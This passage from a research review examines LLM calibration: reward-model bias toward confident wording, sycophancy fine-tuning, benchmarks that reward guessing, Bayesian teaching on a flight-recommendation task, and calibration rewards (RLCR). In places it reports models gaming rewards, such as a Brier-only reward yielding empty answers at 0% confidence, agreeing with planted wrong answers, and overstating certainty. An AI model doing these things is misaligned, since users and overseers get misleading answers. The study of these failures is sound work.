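| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points on average, and ECE rose by 15.8. Without the chat format, which marks the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, ECE still rose by 13.1 points, so the training itself causes most of the increase. The comparison doesn't isolate the stage responsible, because released models combine several kinds of training.

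Reward models may be one cause of overconfidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took replies from a test set for reward models and compared two copies of each, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the reply was the worse one in its original pair. A language model trained on such scores can get a higher reward by stating high confidence, whatever the quality of its answer. In a separate test on common-sense questions, models trained on human preferences gave mostly high confidence scores, while their predecessors gave more varied ones.

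The effect on calibration error is less clear. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model worsens calibration, but its results for Llama3-8B show a lower ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 as accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 99% both before and after, and ECE fell because accuracy rose. On Mistral-7B, ECE rose in five of the six tests with direct answers, but by less than two percentage points. The bias in the reward models is well supported, but it can't be the only source of overconfidence, since Llama was already stating near-certainty before this stage. Rewards that also score the stated confidence can counteract the bias.

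### Sycophancy and the model's own answers

Human feedback can also reward a model for agreeing with the user. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether training a model to agree harms its calibration. Qwen3-8B earned 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. Words that expressed certainty could add up to 0.5. After 750 training steps, its ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 before training and 0.099 for a version fine-tuned on correct answers.

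This is not the collapse that the paper's title describes. If the training had no effect, a difference from the original model at least this large would still arise by chance about 38% of the time. But the result also does not show that sycophancy leaves calibration intact. The training was short, and Qwen had corrected the planted answer in two of the three prompts that Sahoo sampled beforehand. The test also measured the token probabilities of the answer letters, while the reward acted on agreement and wording, so the test could have missed a change in the confidence that the model states to a user.

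Models are also more confident in an answer presented as their own. In the main experiment on this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options to an MMLU question in turn as the answer. In one version, the option appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had written it. In the other, it appeared in the user's message. The researchers then measured the model's confidence that the option was correct in three ways. The average gaps across the six models, in percentage points, were:

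- 15.8 for the token probability of "true" when asked whether the answer was correct
- 18.1 for a stated percentage
- 26.8 for a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high", converted to a number

In each case, the model was more confident when the answer was presented as its own. Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answers, and from about 198% to 315% when the assistant did. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had smaller gaps of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The effect also appeared on school mathematics, on questions about common misconceptions and on MMLU questions without listed options.

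Sycophancy would produce the opposite pattern, with more confidence in the user's answers. The researchers suggest that models treat having given an answer as a sign that it is right. In the multiple-choice experiment that would be a mistake, because the researchers chose the answers and three in four were wrong. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording (for example, one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer"), so the position of the answer may not explain the whole gap. Still, putting the model's answer in a user message before asking how likely it is to be right may be an easy correction. On MMLU, ECE was 9.8 to 26.1 points lower with the answer in the user's message, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

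### Correctness rewards

Replacing human preferences with a correctness reward removes the preference for confident wording, but it pushes the model towards repeating one answer even when it is uncertain. Suppose that on some type of question, a model can only narrow the answer down to three candidates, which are right 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. The log penalty is lowest when the model gives the candidates exactly these probabilities. If it samples its answers at these rates, it will be right 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5% of the time. If it always gives the first candidate, it will be right 40% of the time and get more reward. In the extreme case, its answer consistency is 100% and its accuracy is 40%. The reward also doesn't train the model to state 40% confidence.

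Developers often limit this effect by penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point. Results from released models are also more mixed than the example suggests. In tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition problems. These models had been trained with different combinations of methods, so the tests do not isolate the effect of correctness rewards.

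### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

A correctness reward also discourages abstention. An answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" always gets 0. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks create the same incentive even when developers don't train on them directly, because benchmark scores influence which data, methods and models developers choose. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may reward guessing, because its ten-point scale gives 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors, but 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which could include "I don't know".

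On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. Accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead, although it made more than three times as many errors. If the score were the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, o4-mini would score −56.2 and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

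The proposed remedy is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. The benchmark sets a threshold t and uses the same points as BAS: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the probability of being right, is above the threshold t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. A model that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. At 90%, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. A benchmark can create the same incentive by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for abstaining, which may be easier for people to understand. At t = 0, there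 is no penalty, and the model is told to make its best guess. Under that instruction, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and became slightly more accurate than o4-mini (21.8% versus 20.2%).

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether this scoring would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With ordinary questions, the method reduced all four models' errors but also their accuracy, which fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the method raised every model's score, for example from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. When the stated penalty was 0, scores improved slightly with a different method, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

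### Objections and replies

Users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a test that states a threshold is less realistic than one that does not. Kalai and colleagues concede this, but reply that when the penalty is hidden, the model has to guess how serious an error is, and a wrong guess looks the same as poor knowledge. Benchmarks could instead give each question its own unstated penalty, based on the harm an error would do, but someone would have to estimate that harm. Both kinds of test seem useful. Stating the threshold shows whether a model can adjust how often it abstains, and leaving it out shows whether the model recognizes when an error would matter.

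Scoring only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions also doesn't account for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1932", a limitation the researchers also acknowledge. Scoring stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule would avoid this, but they argue that calibration error can't replace a measure of hallucination, because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. This is a good reason to report both measures. Results for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, already include calibration error alongside accuracy. In mid-2025, no model had a reported accuracy above 30%, and most had calibration errors above 70%.

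Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions will always be unanswerable, such as those about birthdays that no source lists, so better models with web search won't solve the problem by answering everything correctly. They also argue that adding a few hallucination tests can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

The claim that accuracy scores led developers to release models that guess has the weakest support. The experiment shows only that such scores would count against one particular method. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so accuracy does not always decide which models are released. Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers is also not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the extra check, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the threshold rose,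 but not often enough. Changing the benchmarks may give developers a reason to fix this, but a model still needs a reliable estimate of its own accuracy to follow the rule.

### Where frontier models stand

Most of the recent evidence on leading models concerns wrong answers and abstentions, because developers publish few calibration figures. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 67, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test of factual knowledge. Scores run from −100 to 100, with points added for right answers, points deducted for wrong ones and no penalty for declining to answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The two versions are not directly comparable, but the improvement is probably real, because the newer version leaves out questions that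 had become too easy, and removing them lowered most models' scores.

Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and scored 67, which implies that it answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it didn't get right, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, had the lowest rate, 4%. But it ranked below three settings of Fable 5.2, the lowest of which scored 64, so it can't have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. A low rate is also weak evidence of knowledge, since the third-lowest, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

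Which of these models is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, the penalty that corresponds to a 90% threshold, Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than if it declined every question. The model might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty, but these results don't show whether it would.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which report safety tests on its new models, show uneven progress. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved markedly over Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination and sycophancy. But it found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. It also found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its score after subtracting errors was slightly lower.

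## Fine-tuning on the answers of a Bayesian model

Penalizing wrong answers discourages guessing, but it doesn't show a model how to form a good estimate from evidence. A more direct approach is to train the model to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tried this on a task small enough for the program to compute every update. The models learned more from the program's guesses than from the correct answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong.

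### The flight task

The model acts as a travel assistant for a simulated user over five rounds. In each round, the model sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, and the user then reveals which flight they prefer. The user's tastes stay the same throughout, and the model has to infer them from these choices.

Qiu and colleagues represent a user's tastes as a vector θ of four numbers, one for each flight feature. Each number is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. For price, −1 means a strong preference for cheap flights, 1 a strong preference for expensive ones, and 0 indifference. This gives 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, leaving out the one who is indifferent to every feature. Each flight's features are scaled from 0 to 1. The user multiplies each feature by the matching number in θ, adds the results and picks the flight with the highest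 total.

The program, called the Bayesian Assistant, first gives all 624 vectors the same probability. Simulated users never make mistakes, so the likelihood of a choice is 1 under the vectors that would have produced it and 0 under the rest. Each update therefore eliminates the vectors that the choice contradicts and divides the probability equally among those that remain. The program recommends the flight that scores highest under the average of the remaining vectors.

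A version with only duration and price has 5² − 1 = 24 possible users, so each vector starts at 1/24. Suppose the first two rounds offer these flights, where 0 is the shortest or cheapest and 1 the longest or most expensive:

| Round | Flight | Duration | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | B | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | C | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | D | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | E | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | F | 0.9 | 0.5 |

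The user picks A in round 1. Nine of the 24 vectors lead to that choice: all five with −1 for duration, and four of the five with −0.5. By Bayes' rule, each of the nine now has a probability of (1 × 1/24) / (9/24) = 1/9. Their average is −0.78 for duration and 0.11 for price. The program now assigns a probability of 1 to the user liking short flights, but its estimate of the user's attitude to price is still very uncertain.

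In round 2, the average vector gives D a score of −0.13, E −0.30 and F −0.64, so the program recommends D. The user picks E. Only three vectors fit both choices, so each now has a probability of 1/3, and the average for price falls to −0.67. The recommendation was wrong, but it was a good guess, because six of the nine possible users remaining after round 1 would have chosen D.

### Results

After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The Bayesian Assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. It still made mistakes after five rounds because five choices rarely reveal a user's preferences completely.

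Existing language models learned much less from the choices. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 37% after both the first and fifth rounds. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%, and Llama 3 70B, the best of the eight models, from 45% to 58%. The accuracy of 720 people who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users rose from 39% to 47%. Asking Gemma to reason step by step or giving it 30 rounds made little difference.

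Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models on 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each possible user. In one version of these conversations, the assistant always recommends the flight that the user goes on to choose. In the other, it gives the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including the early wrong ones. Training took about an hour per model. The table shows accuracy after five rounds on the flight task and on two tasks that the models were not trained on.

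| Task | Model | Original | Trained on true choices | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
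| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Training on the Bayesian guesses worked better in all nine comparisons. Hotels are a mild test of transfer, because they also have four features and the simulated users have the same kind of preference vector. Shopping is a harder test, because it uses descriptions of real products and users want things like a machine-washable shirt in size XL, so an exact Bayesian model would be difficult to write. Models fine-tuned directly on shopping conversations did even better, at 81% to 84%, but such data may be expensive to collect.

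These gains probably don't come only from better updating. Training may also have taught the model to compare flights against a user's preferences, since the original Gemma model was right only 38% of the time even when the prompt included the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of those preferences.

### Why wrong guesses can teach more than an answer key

In round 2 of the example, nine possible users have behaved identically so far. If a model trains on their true choices, the target is D for six of them and E for three, and the conversation gives no way to tell which. A third of the examples therefore train the model to give an answer that the evidence does not support. The Bayesian Assistant recommends D in all nine cases, so the model can learn a consistent link between the evidence and the answer.

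The answer key should also work with enough data and a flexible enough model, because the log penalty would lead the model to give D a probability of 2/3 and E 1/3, the correct Bayesian predictions. The guesses probably work better because they remove this randomness from the training targets. But that may not be the whole explanation, since fine-tuning on more examples brought no significant improvement.

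Random errors in the training data do not help by themselves. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on true choices but replaced 40% of them with random wrong flights, a share close to the Bayesian Assistant's overall error rate. After five rounds, this model's accuracy was 45%, compared with 76% for the model trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses.

### Inside the trained models

*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a blog post about the work, suggested that language models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference". Accuracy can't establish this, because a model could reach the same recommendations in another way. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked inside the same fine-tuned models. It tested whether a model behaves like the Bayesian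 Assistant, represents the same beliefs, uses those beliefs, and turns them into a choice in the same way. The main results are for Gemma 2 9B.

The model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant on 84% of recommendations, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices. The original model's agreement was close to chance. When the Bayesian-trained model disagreed with the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The model trained on true choices gave 48% and 26%, so its errors depended less on how good the flights were.

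Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that both trained models put more probability on their recommendation than the Assistant did, but that comparison depends on how one converts the Assistant's scores into probabilities. When confidence is compared with accuracy, only the answer-key model looks overconfident on average. It gave its recommendation an average probability of 0.72 but was right only 61% of the time. The Bayesian-trained model's average was 0.74, close to its 76% accuracy in the original study. These averages do not establish calibration at each confidence level, but they suggest that imitating definite guesses did not make the Bayesian-trained model overconfident overall.

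To test for beliefs, the researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimated from a model's internal activity what the Assistant would believe about each of the user's preferences. Before the last round, the probes' error, measured as the divergence between their probability distribution and the Assistant's, was 0.25 for the Bayesian-trained model and 0.40 for the other trained model. A probe that treated every preference as equally likely would have an error between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. The beliefs became readable in the middle layers of both trained models, but not in the original.

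A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers next altered the model's beliefs directly. They averaged its internal activity over 500 conversations in which the Assistant was most confident of a particular preference, such as a liking for short flights. They then blended this average into the model's activity during a new conversation and checked whether the model's recommendation changed when the Assistant's would. A model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5 on this measure. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 and the answer-key model 0.52, while blending in random activity had almost no effect. Because the researchers chose the layers and blending strength to suit the Bayesian-trained model, the test may underestimate how much the answer-key model uses its beliefs.

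The researchers also swapped beliefs between the two models. The answer-key model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61, while the Bayesian-trained model's fell from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs therefore explain part of the difference, but the models also differ in how they use them. The researchers then put the beliefs the probes had read into the Assistant's own formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the Assistant by nine percentage points for the answer-key model, to 78%, but by only two for the Bayesian-trained model, to 86%, so the Bayesian-trained model was already making nearly full use of the beliefs the probes could find.

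Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that Bayesian training produces a model that only partly satisfies the last two requirements. Its beliefs are less accurate than the Assistant's, and it doesn't seem to revise them round by round. When the researchers restricted which parts of the conversation the model could draw on, agreement fell from 84% to 68% if it had to combine all the evidence at once, and to 56% if it had to pass a running estimate from each round to the next. The model's behavior is closer to combining the evidence at once than to updating a running estimate, though neither describes it well.

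The results for Qwen are weaker. Changing its beliefs had almost no effect on its recommendations, and putting those beliefs into the Assistant's formula helped both versions by about the same amount. The original study had already found something similar with a method that chose flights using each model's ratings of the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5. After Bayesian training, this method was right 72% of the time for Gemma but only 36% for Qwen, although Qwen's direct recommendations were right 68% of the time. Qwen's answers about the user's preferences therefore had little connection to its recommendations.

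### Training on whole distributions

Qiu and colleagues had to write their Bayesian model by hand for one task, and its guesses don't convey how likely each guess is to be right. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) addresses both limitations. A language model writes a short scenario with several questions, such as how strong an athlete is given the results of a few matches. A language model then translates the scenario into a probabilistic program, which specifies the unknown quantities, their prior probabilities and how they produce the observations. Standard algorithms run the program to estimate the posterior for each question. The researchers produced 14,912 scenarios about sports, healthcare and general subjects, with 59,633 questions.

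The answers are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the fine-tuned model learns to spread its token probabilities over these numbers as the posterior does. If the program gives answer k a probability p_k and the model gives it q_k, the training penalty is

−Σ p_k ln q_k

As in pretraining, the model gets the lowest penalty when it matches the target probabilities. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on only the posterior's average, treating that average as certain.

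On questions about sports, training raised the squared correlation between Llama 3 8B's estimates and people's from 0.51 to 0.78. Programs from earlier research reached 0.77. The trained models also came closer to the programs' answers on new kinds of scenario, and training on sports alone improved their answers about healthcare. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on the programs' questions than the original Llama 3 8B, but this may be due as much to the programs as to Gemini. A language model wrote the programs, and another reasonable reader could make different assumptions about how often a strong athlete loses. Agreement with human estimates is therefore better evidence that the training works than agreement with the programs.

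Training on distributions also improved Llama's calibration on ordinary multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.112, compared with 0.216 for the version trained only on averages, while accuracy barely changed (from 60.0% to 61.2%). Much of this improvement could come from a general softening of extreme probabilities, since temperature scaling alone cut the original model's ECE to 0.100. But temperature scaling needs labelled examples from each test, and applying it to the trained model lowered ECE further, to 0.069. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the original model with temperature scaling was slightly better calibrated than the trained one (ECE of 0.023 versus 0.032).

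Zhang and colleagues also tried the flight task. Llama's ECE fell from 0.467 to 0.218, but its accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.3%. The training made the model less overconfident but did not teach it to learn a user's tastes. Bayesian updating learned on one kind of problem evidently does not always transfer to others.

### Training on prose about probability

Both methods train on answers that a program has calculated. An easier option is to add ordinary writing that explains or uses probability, such as statistics textbooks, medical case discussions and forecasters' notes. No published experiment appears to test this directly. A fair test would continue training two copies of the same base model on equal amounts of text, with much more probabilistic reasoning in one copy's text, and then compare how the copies update on evidence and how well calibrated they are on new problems.

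Indirect evidence gives some reason for doubt. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) examined a popular pretraining dataset and found that expressions of uncertainty were associated with answers on question-and-answer websites, and expressions of certainty with questions. A model could learn this pattern without learning when people have good reason to write "I think". The study also tested 50 expressions of certainty, uncertainty or evidence in prompts and found that accuracy could vary by more than 80% between them. Text that works through an update from prior to posterior might teach more than text that only sounds cautious, but that is a guess.

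### Errors of belief and errors of action

Most of the models in the original flight study are old, and more recent evidence on models without this fine-tuning is mixed. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger ones accumulated evidence better, with updates that occasionally matched the Bayesian posterior. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that updates were approximately Bayesian early in long strategic interactions but became less so later. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) still concluded that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt.

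*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's mistakes into errors in its stated probability and errors in acting on that probability. Suppose a needless hail warning carries a loss of 3 and a missed hailstorm a loss of 7. If the evidence supports a 40% chance of hail, the expected loss is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 with a warning and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 without one. A model that fails to warn has an expected loss 1.0 higher than necessary, which the paper calls its total regret. This regret comes entirely from the stated probability if the model said 20%, since not warning is the right decision at 20%, and entirely from the decision if it said 40%. A model can also state 20% but issue the warning anyway, and then the two errors cancel.

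The researchers first gave models a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and asked about a new case. With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors that led to a loss when they reasoned before answering. With five features, GPT-5.5's average regret was 0.021 with reasoning, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss, and most of it came from errors in its beliefs. Without reasoning, its regret was 0.034, and more than half came from decisions that didn't fit the probability it stated.

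Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with four different rewards. One task used an expert-built probabilistic model of hailstorms near Denver, which let the researchers reward Qwen3-8B for stating a probability close to the true posterior. They asked for the decision either in a separate conversation or right after it stated its probability. The table shows how much each reward changed Qwen3-8B's losses on this task.

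| What the reward favours | Loss from beliefs | Total regret, separate conversations | Total regret, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Good decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Each of these on half the examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Accurate probabilities, then decisions that fit them | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

On the hail task, rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities but hardly improved decisions made in separate conversations. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but hardly improved the probabilities, perhaps because the model learned which reports call for a warning without learning to estimate the chance of hail. A test on clinical notes gave a similar result, but on the table task about two-thirds of the improvement in beliefs carried over to separate decisions. An overseer who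 checks only a model's stated probabilities could therefore be wrong about how it will act. On the hail task, asking for the probability first in the same conversation made the model's decisions agree more closely with its probabilities.

### When the teacher's assumptions are wrong

The Bayesian Assistant in the flight study had unusually good information because its prior was correct. It started with equal probabilities for all 624 users, and the simulated users were equally common. Qiu and colleagues also trained Gemma on guesses from Assistants with other priors. Gemma's accuracy after five rounds was 76% with the correct prior, 71% with a prior taken from its own initial assumptions, and 66% with one that reversed those assumptions. All three are far above the original 37%, so a poor prior reduced the benefit of training but did not remove it.

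A wrong assumption about how people choose can cause more lasting errors. In the worked example, suppose the user likes expensive flights but picks E by mistake. The program then gives the user's true vector a probability of 0, and no later choice can raise it. When simulated users picked a wrong flight between 10% and 60% of the time, the fine-tuned Gemma was more accurate than the Assistant it had learned from. It was also more accurate when 500 real people chose the flights, since only about 60% of their choices matched the preferences they had stated. Gemma had only approximated the Assistant's rule, which may have made it less sensitive to such mistakes. The advantage over the original models was smaller with real people. The original models did well from the start because most people like cheap flights, but did not improve over the rounds.

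A model can't learn from imitation what its teacher leaves out altogether. If users also cared about the airline, the Assistant would attribute choices based on airline to price or duration, and a model that copied it perfectly would make the same error. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses this problem in a simplified mathematical setting, without language models. It shows that when the teacher lacks a factor that affects the true answer, training the student to match the teacher does not recover that factor.

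It can also be unclear which assumptions are wrong. In Sun and colleagues' table task, the "true" posterior depends only on how many features a case has, but this rule isn't in the prompt. A model could just as reasonably look for past cases with exactly the same features. When the researchers scored the answers by that rule instead, average regret with five features fell by 25%, and GPT-5.5's regret with reasoning fell to about zero. The apparent reasoning errors came from a different assumption about the data. Training GPT-5.5 on the "true" posteriors would have taught it this task's hidden rule, which might not hold elsewhere.

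All the fine-tuning experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason at length, would benefit as much. If a problem is simple enough for an exact Bayesian teacher, such models might instead write and run a program that does the calculation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* suggests that current models with suitable tools can already make complex updates. The case for fine-tuning is therefore strongest on problems that are too messy to program. Those problems have no exact teacher, so a model would have to transfer what it learned from simpler ones. The shopping results are encouraging about such transfer, but the flight results of Zhang and colleagues are not.

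## Reinforcement learning that rewards calibrated confidence

An exact Bayesian teacher exists only for problems that can be written as a probability model. Reinforcement learning can train stated confidence without such a model, on any question with a checkable answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added one term to the usual correctness reward and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

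### The reward and one training step

The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

The first term is the correctness reward and the second is the Brier penalty. The total reward is therefore 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. At 90% confidence (q = 0.9), these are 0.99 and −0.81.

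In each training step, the model writes 32 responses to the same question. Each response contains some reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and a confidence level. A program checks the answer and calculates the reward, which includes a bonus for having all the parts in the right order. The training algorithm, a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It adjusts the parameters to make responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. The table shows this for a group of four responses.

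| Response | Correctness reward | Minus group average | RLCR reward | Minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% confident | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Right, 50% confident | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Wrong, 90% confident | 0 | −0.50 | −0.81 | −1.04 |
| Wrong, 10% confident | 0 | −0.50 | −0.01 | −0.24 |

The correctness reward discourages both wrong responses equally. RLCR discourages the confident one more than four times as strongly.

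### Why the reward needs both terms

Earlier methods trained confidence without rewarding accuracy. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer, using its measured accuracy as the target. Such targets go out of date if further training makes the model more accurate. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) used reinforcement learning instead. After answering, the model states a confidence q and receives a reward of ln q if the answer was right and ln(1 − q) if it was wrong. This is the log score with its sign reversed, so the model earns the most on average by stating its confidence honestly. But a wrong answer at 1% confidence receives the same reward as a right answer at 99%.

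Damani and colleagues tested a reward of this kind on whole responses. They continued training a model that had already been trained for correctness, using only the Brier penalty. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it a perfect Brier score. When they applied the penalty only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but calibration was worse than with RLCR (ECE of 0.08 versus 0.03).

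### Results inside and outside the training domain

The main experiments started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer with too little information. They trained the other version on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. For comparison, they also trained models with a plain correctness reward, and a separate 7B classifier to judge those models' answers.

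| Training data | Method | Accuracy, same domain | ECE, same domain | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Original model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
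| Mathematics | Correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness reward and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

In the training domain, RLCR made the models much better calibrated and lowered their accuracy by less than one percentage point. The classifier did nearly as well there, and on mathematics it separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did (AUROC of 0.78 versus 0.67). But the classifier transferred less well to other domains, and it requires running a second large model.

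Outside the training domain, the correctness reward left the models worse calibrated than before training. RLCR improved their calibration, but an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is still a large error. The averages can also mislead, because the model trained for correctness on HotpotQA stated between 85% and 100% confidence on nearly everything and so looked well calibrated on a common-sense test where it happened to be right about 90% of the time.

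Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. On HotpotQA, asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, but cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

Damani and colleagues also tried to improve the analyses on mathematics by first fine-tuning the model on 500 examples written by DeepSeek-R1. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy in other domains fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the answer. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to put arbitrary numbers there brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

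The benefit varies between models. On HotpotQA, training with RLCR instead of the correctness reward reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

### When giving up pays

Adding a correctness reward doesn't always prevent the collapse to empty answers. It depends on how heavily the Brier penalty counts. Suppose the penalty has a weight k, so that the reward is y − k(q − y)². If the model has probability p of being right and states it honestly, the expected penalty is

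k × (p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²) = kp(1 − p)

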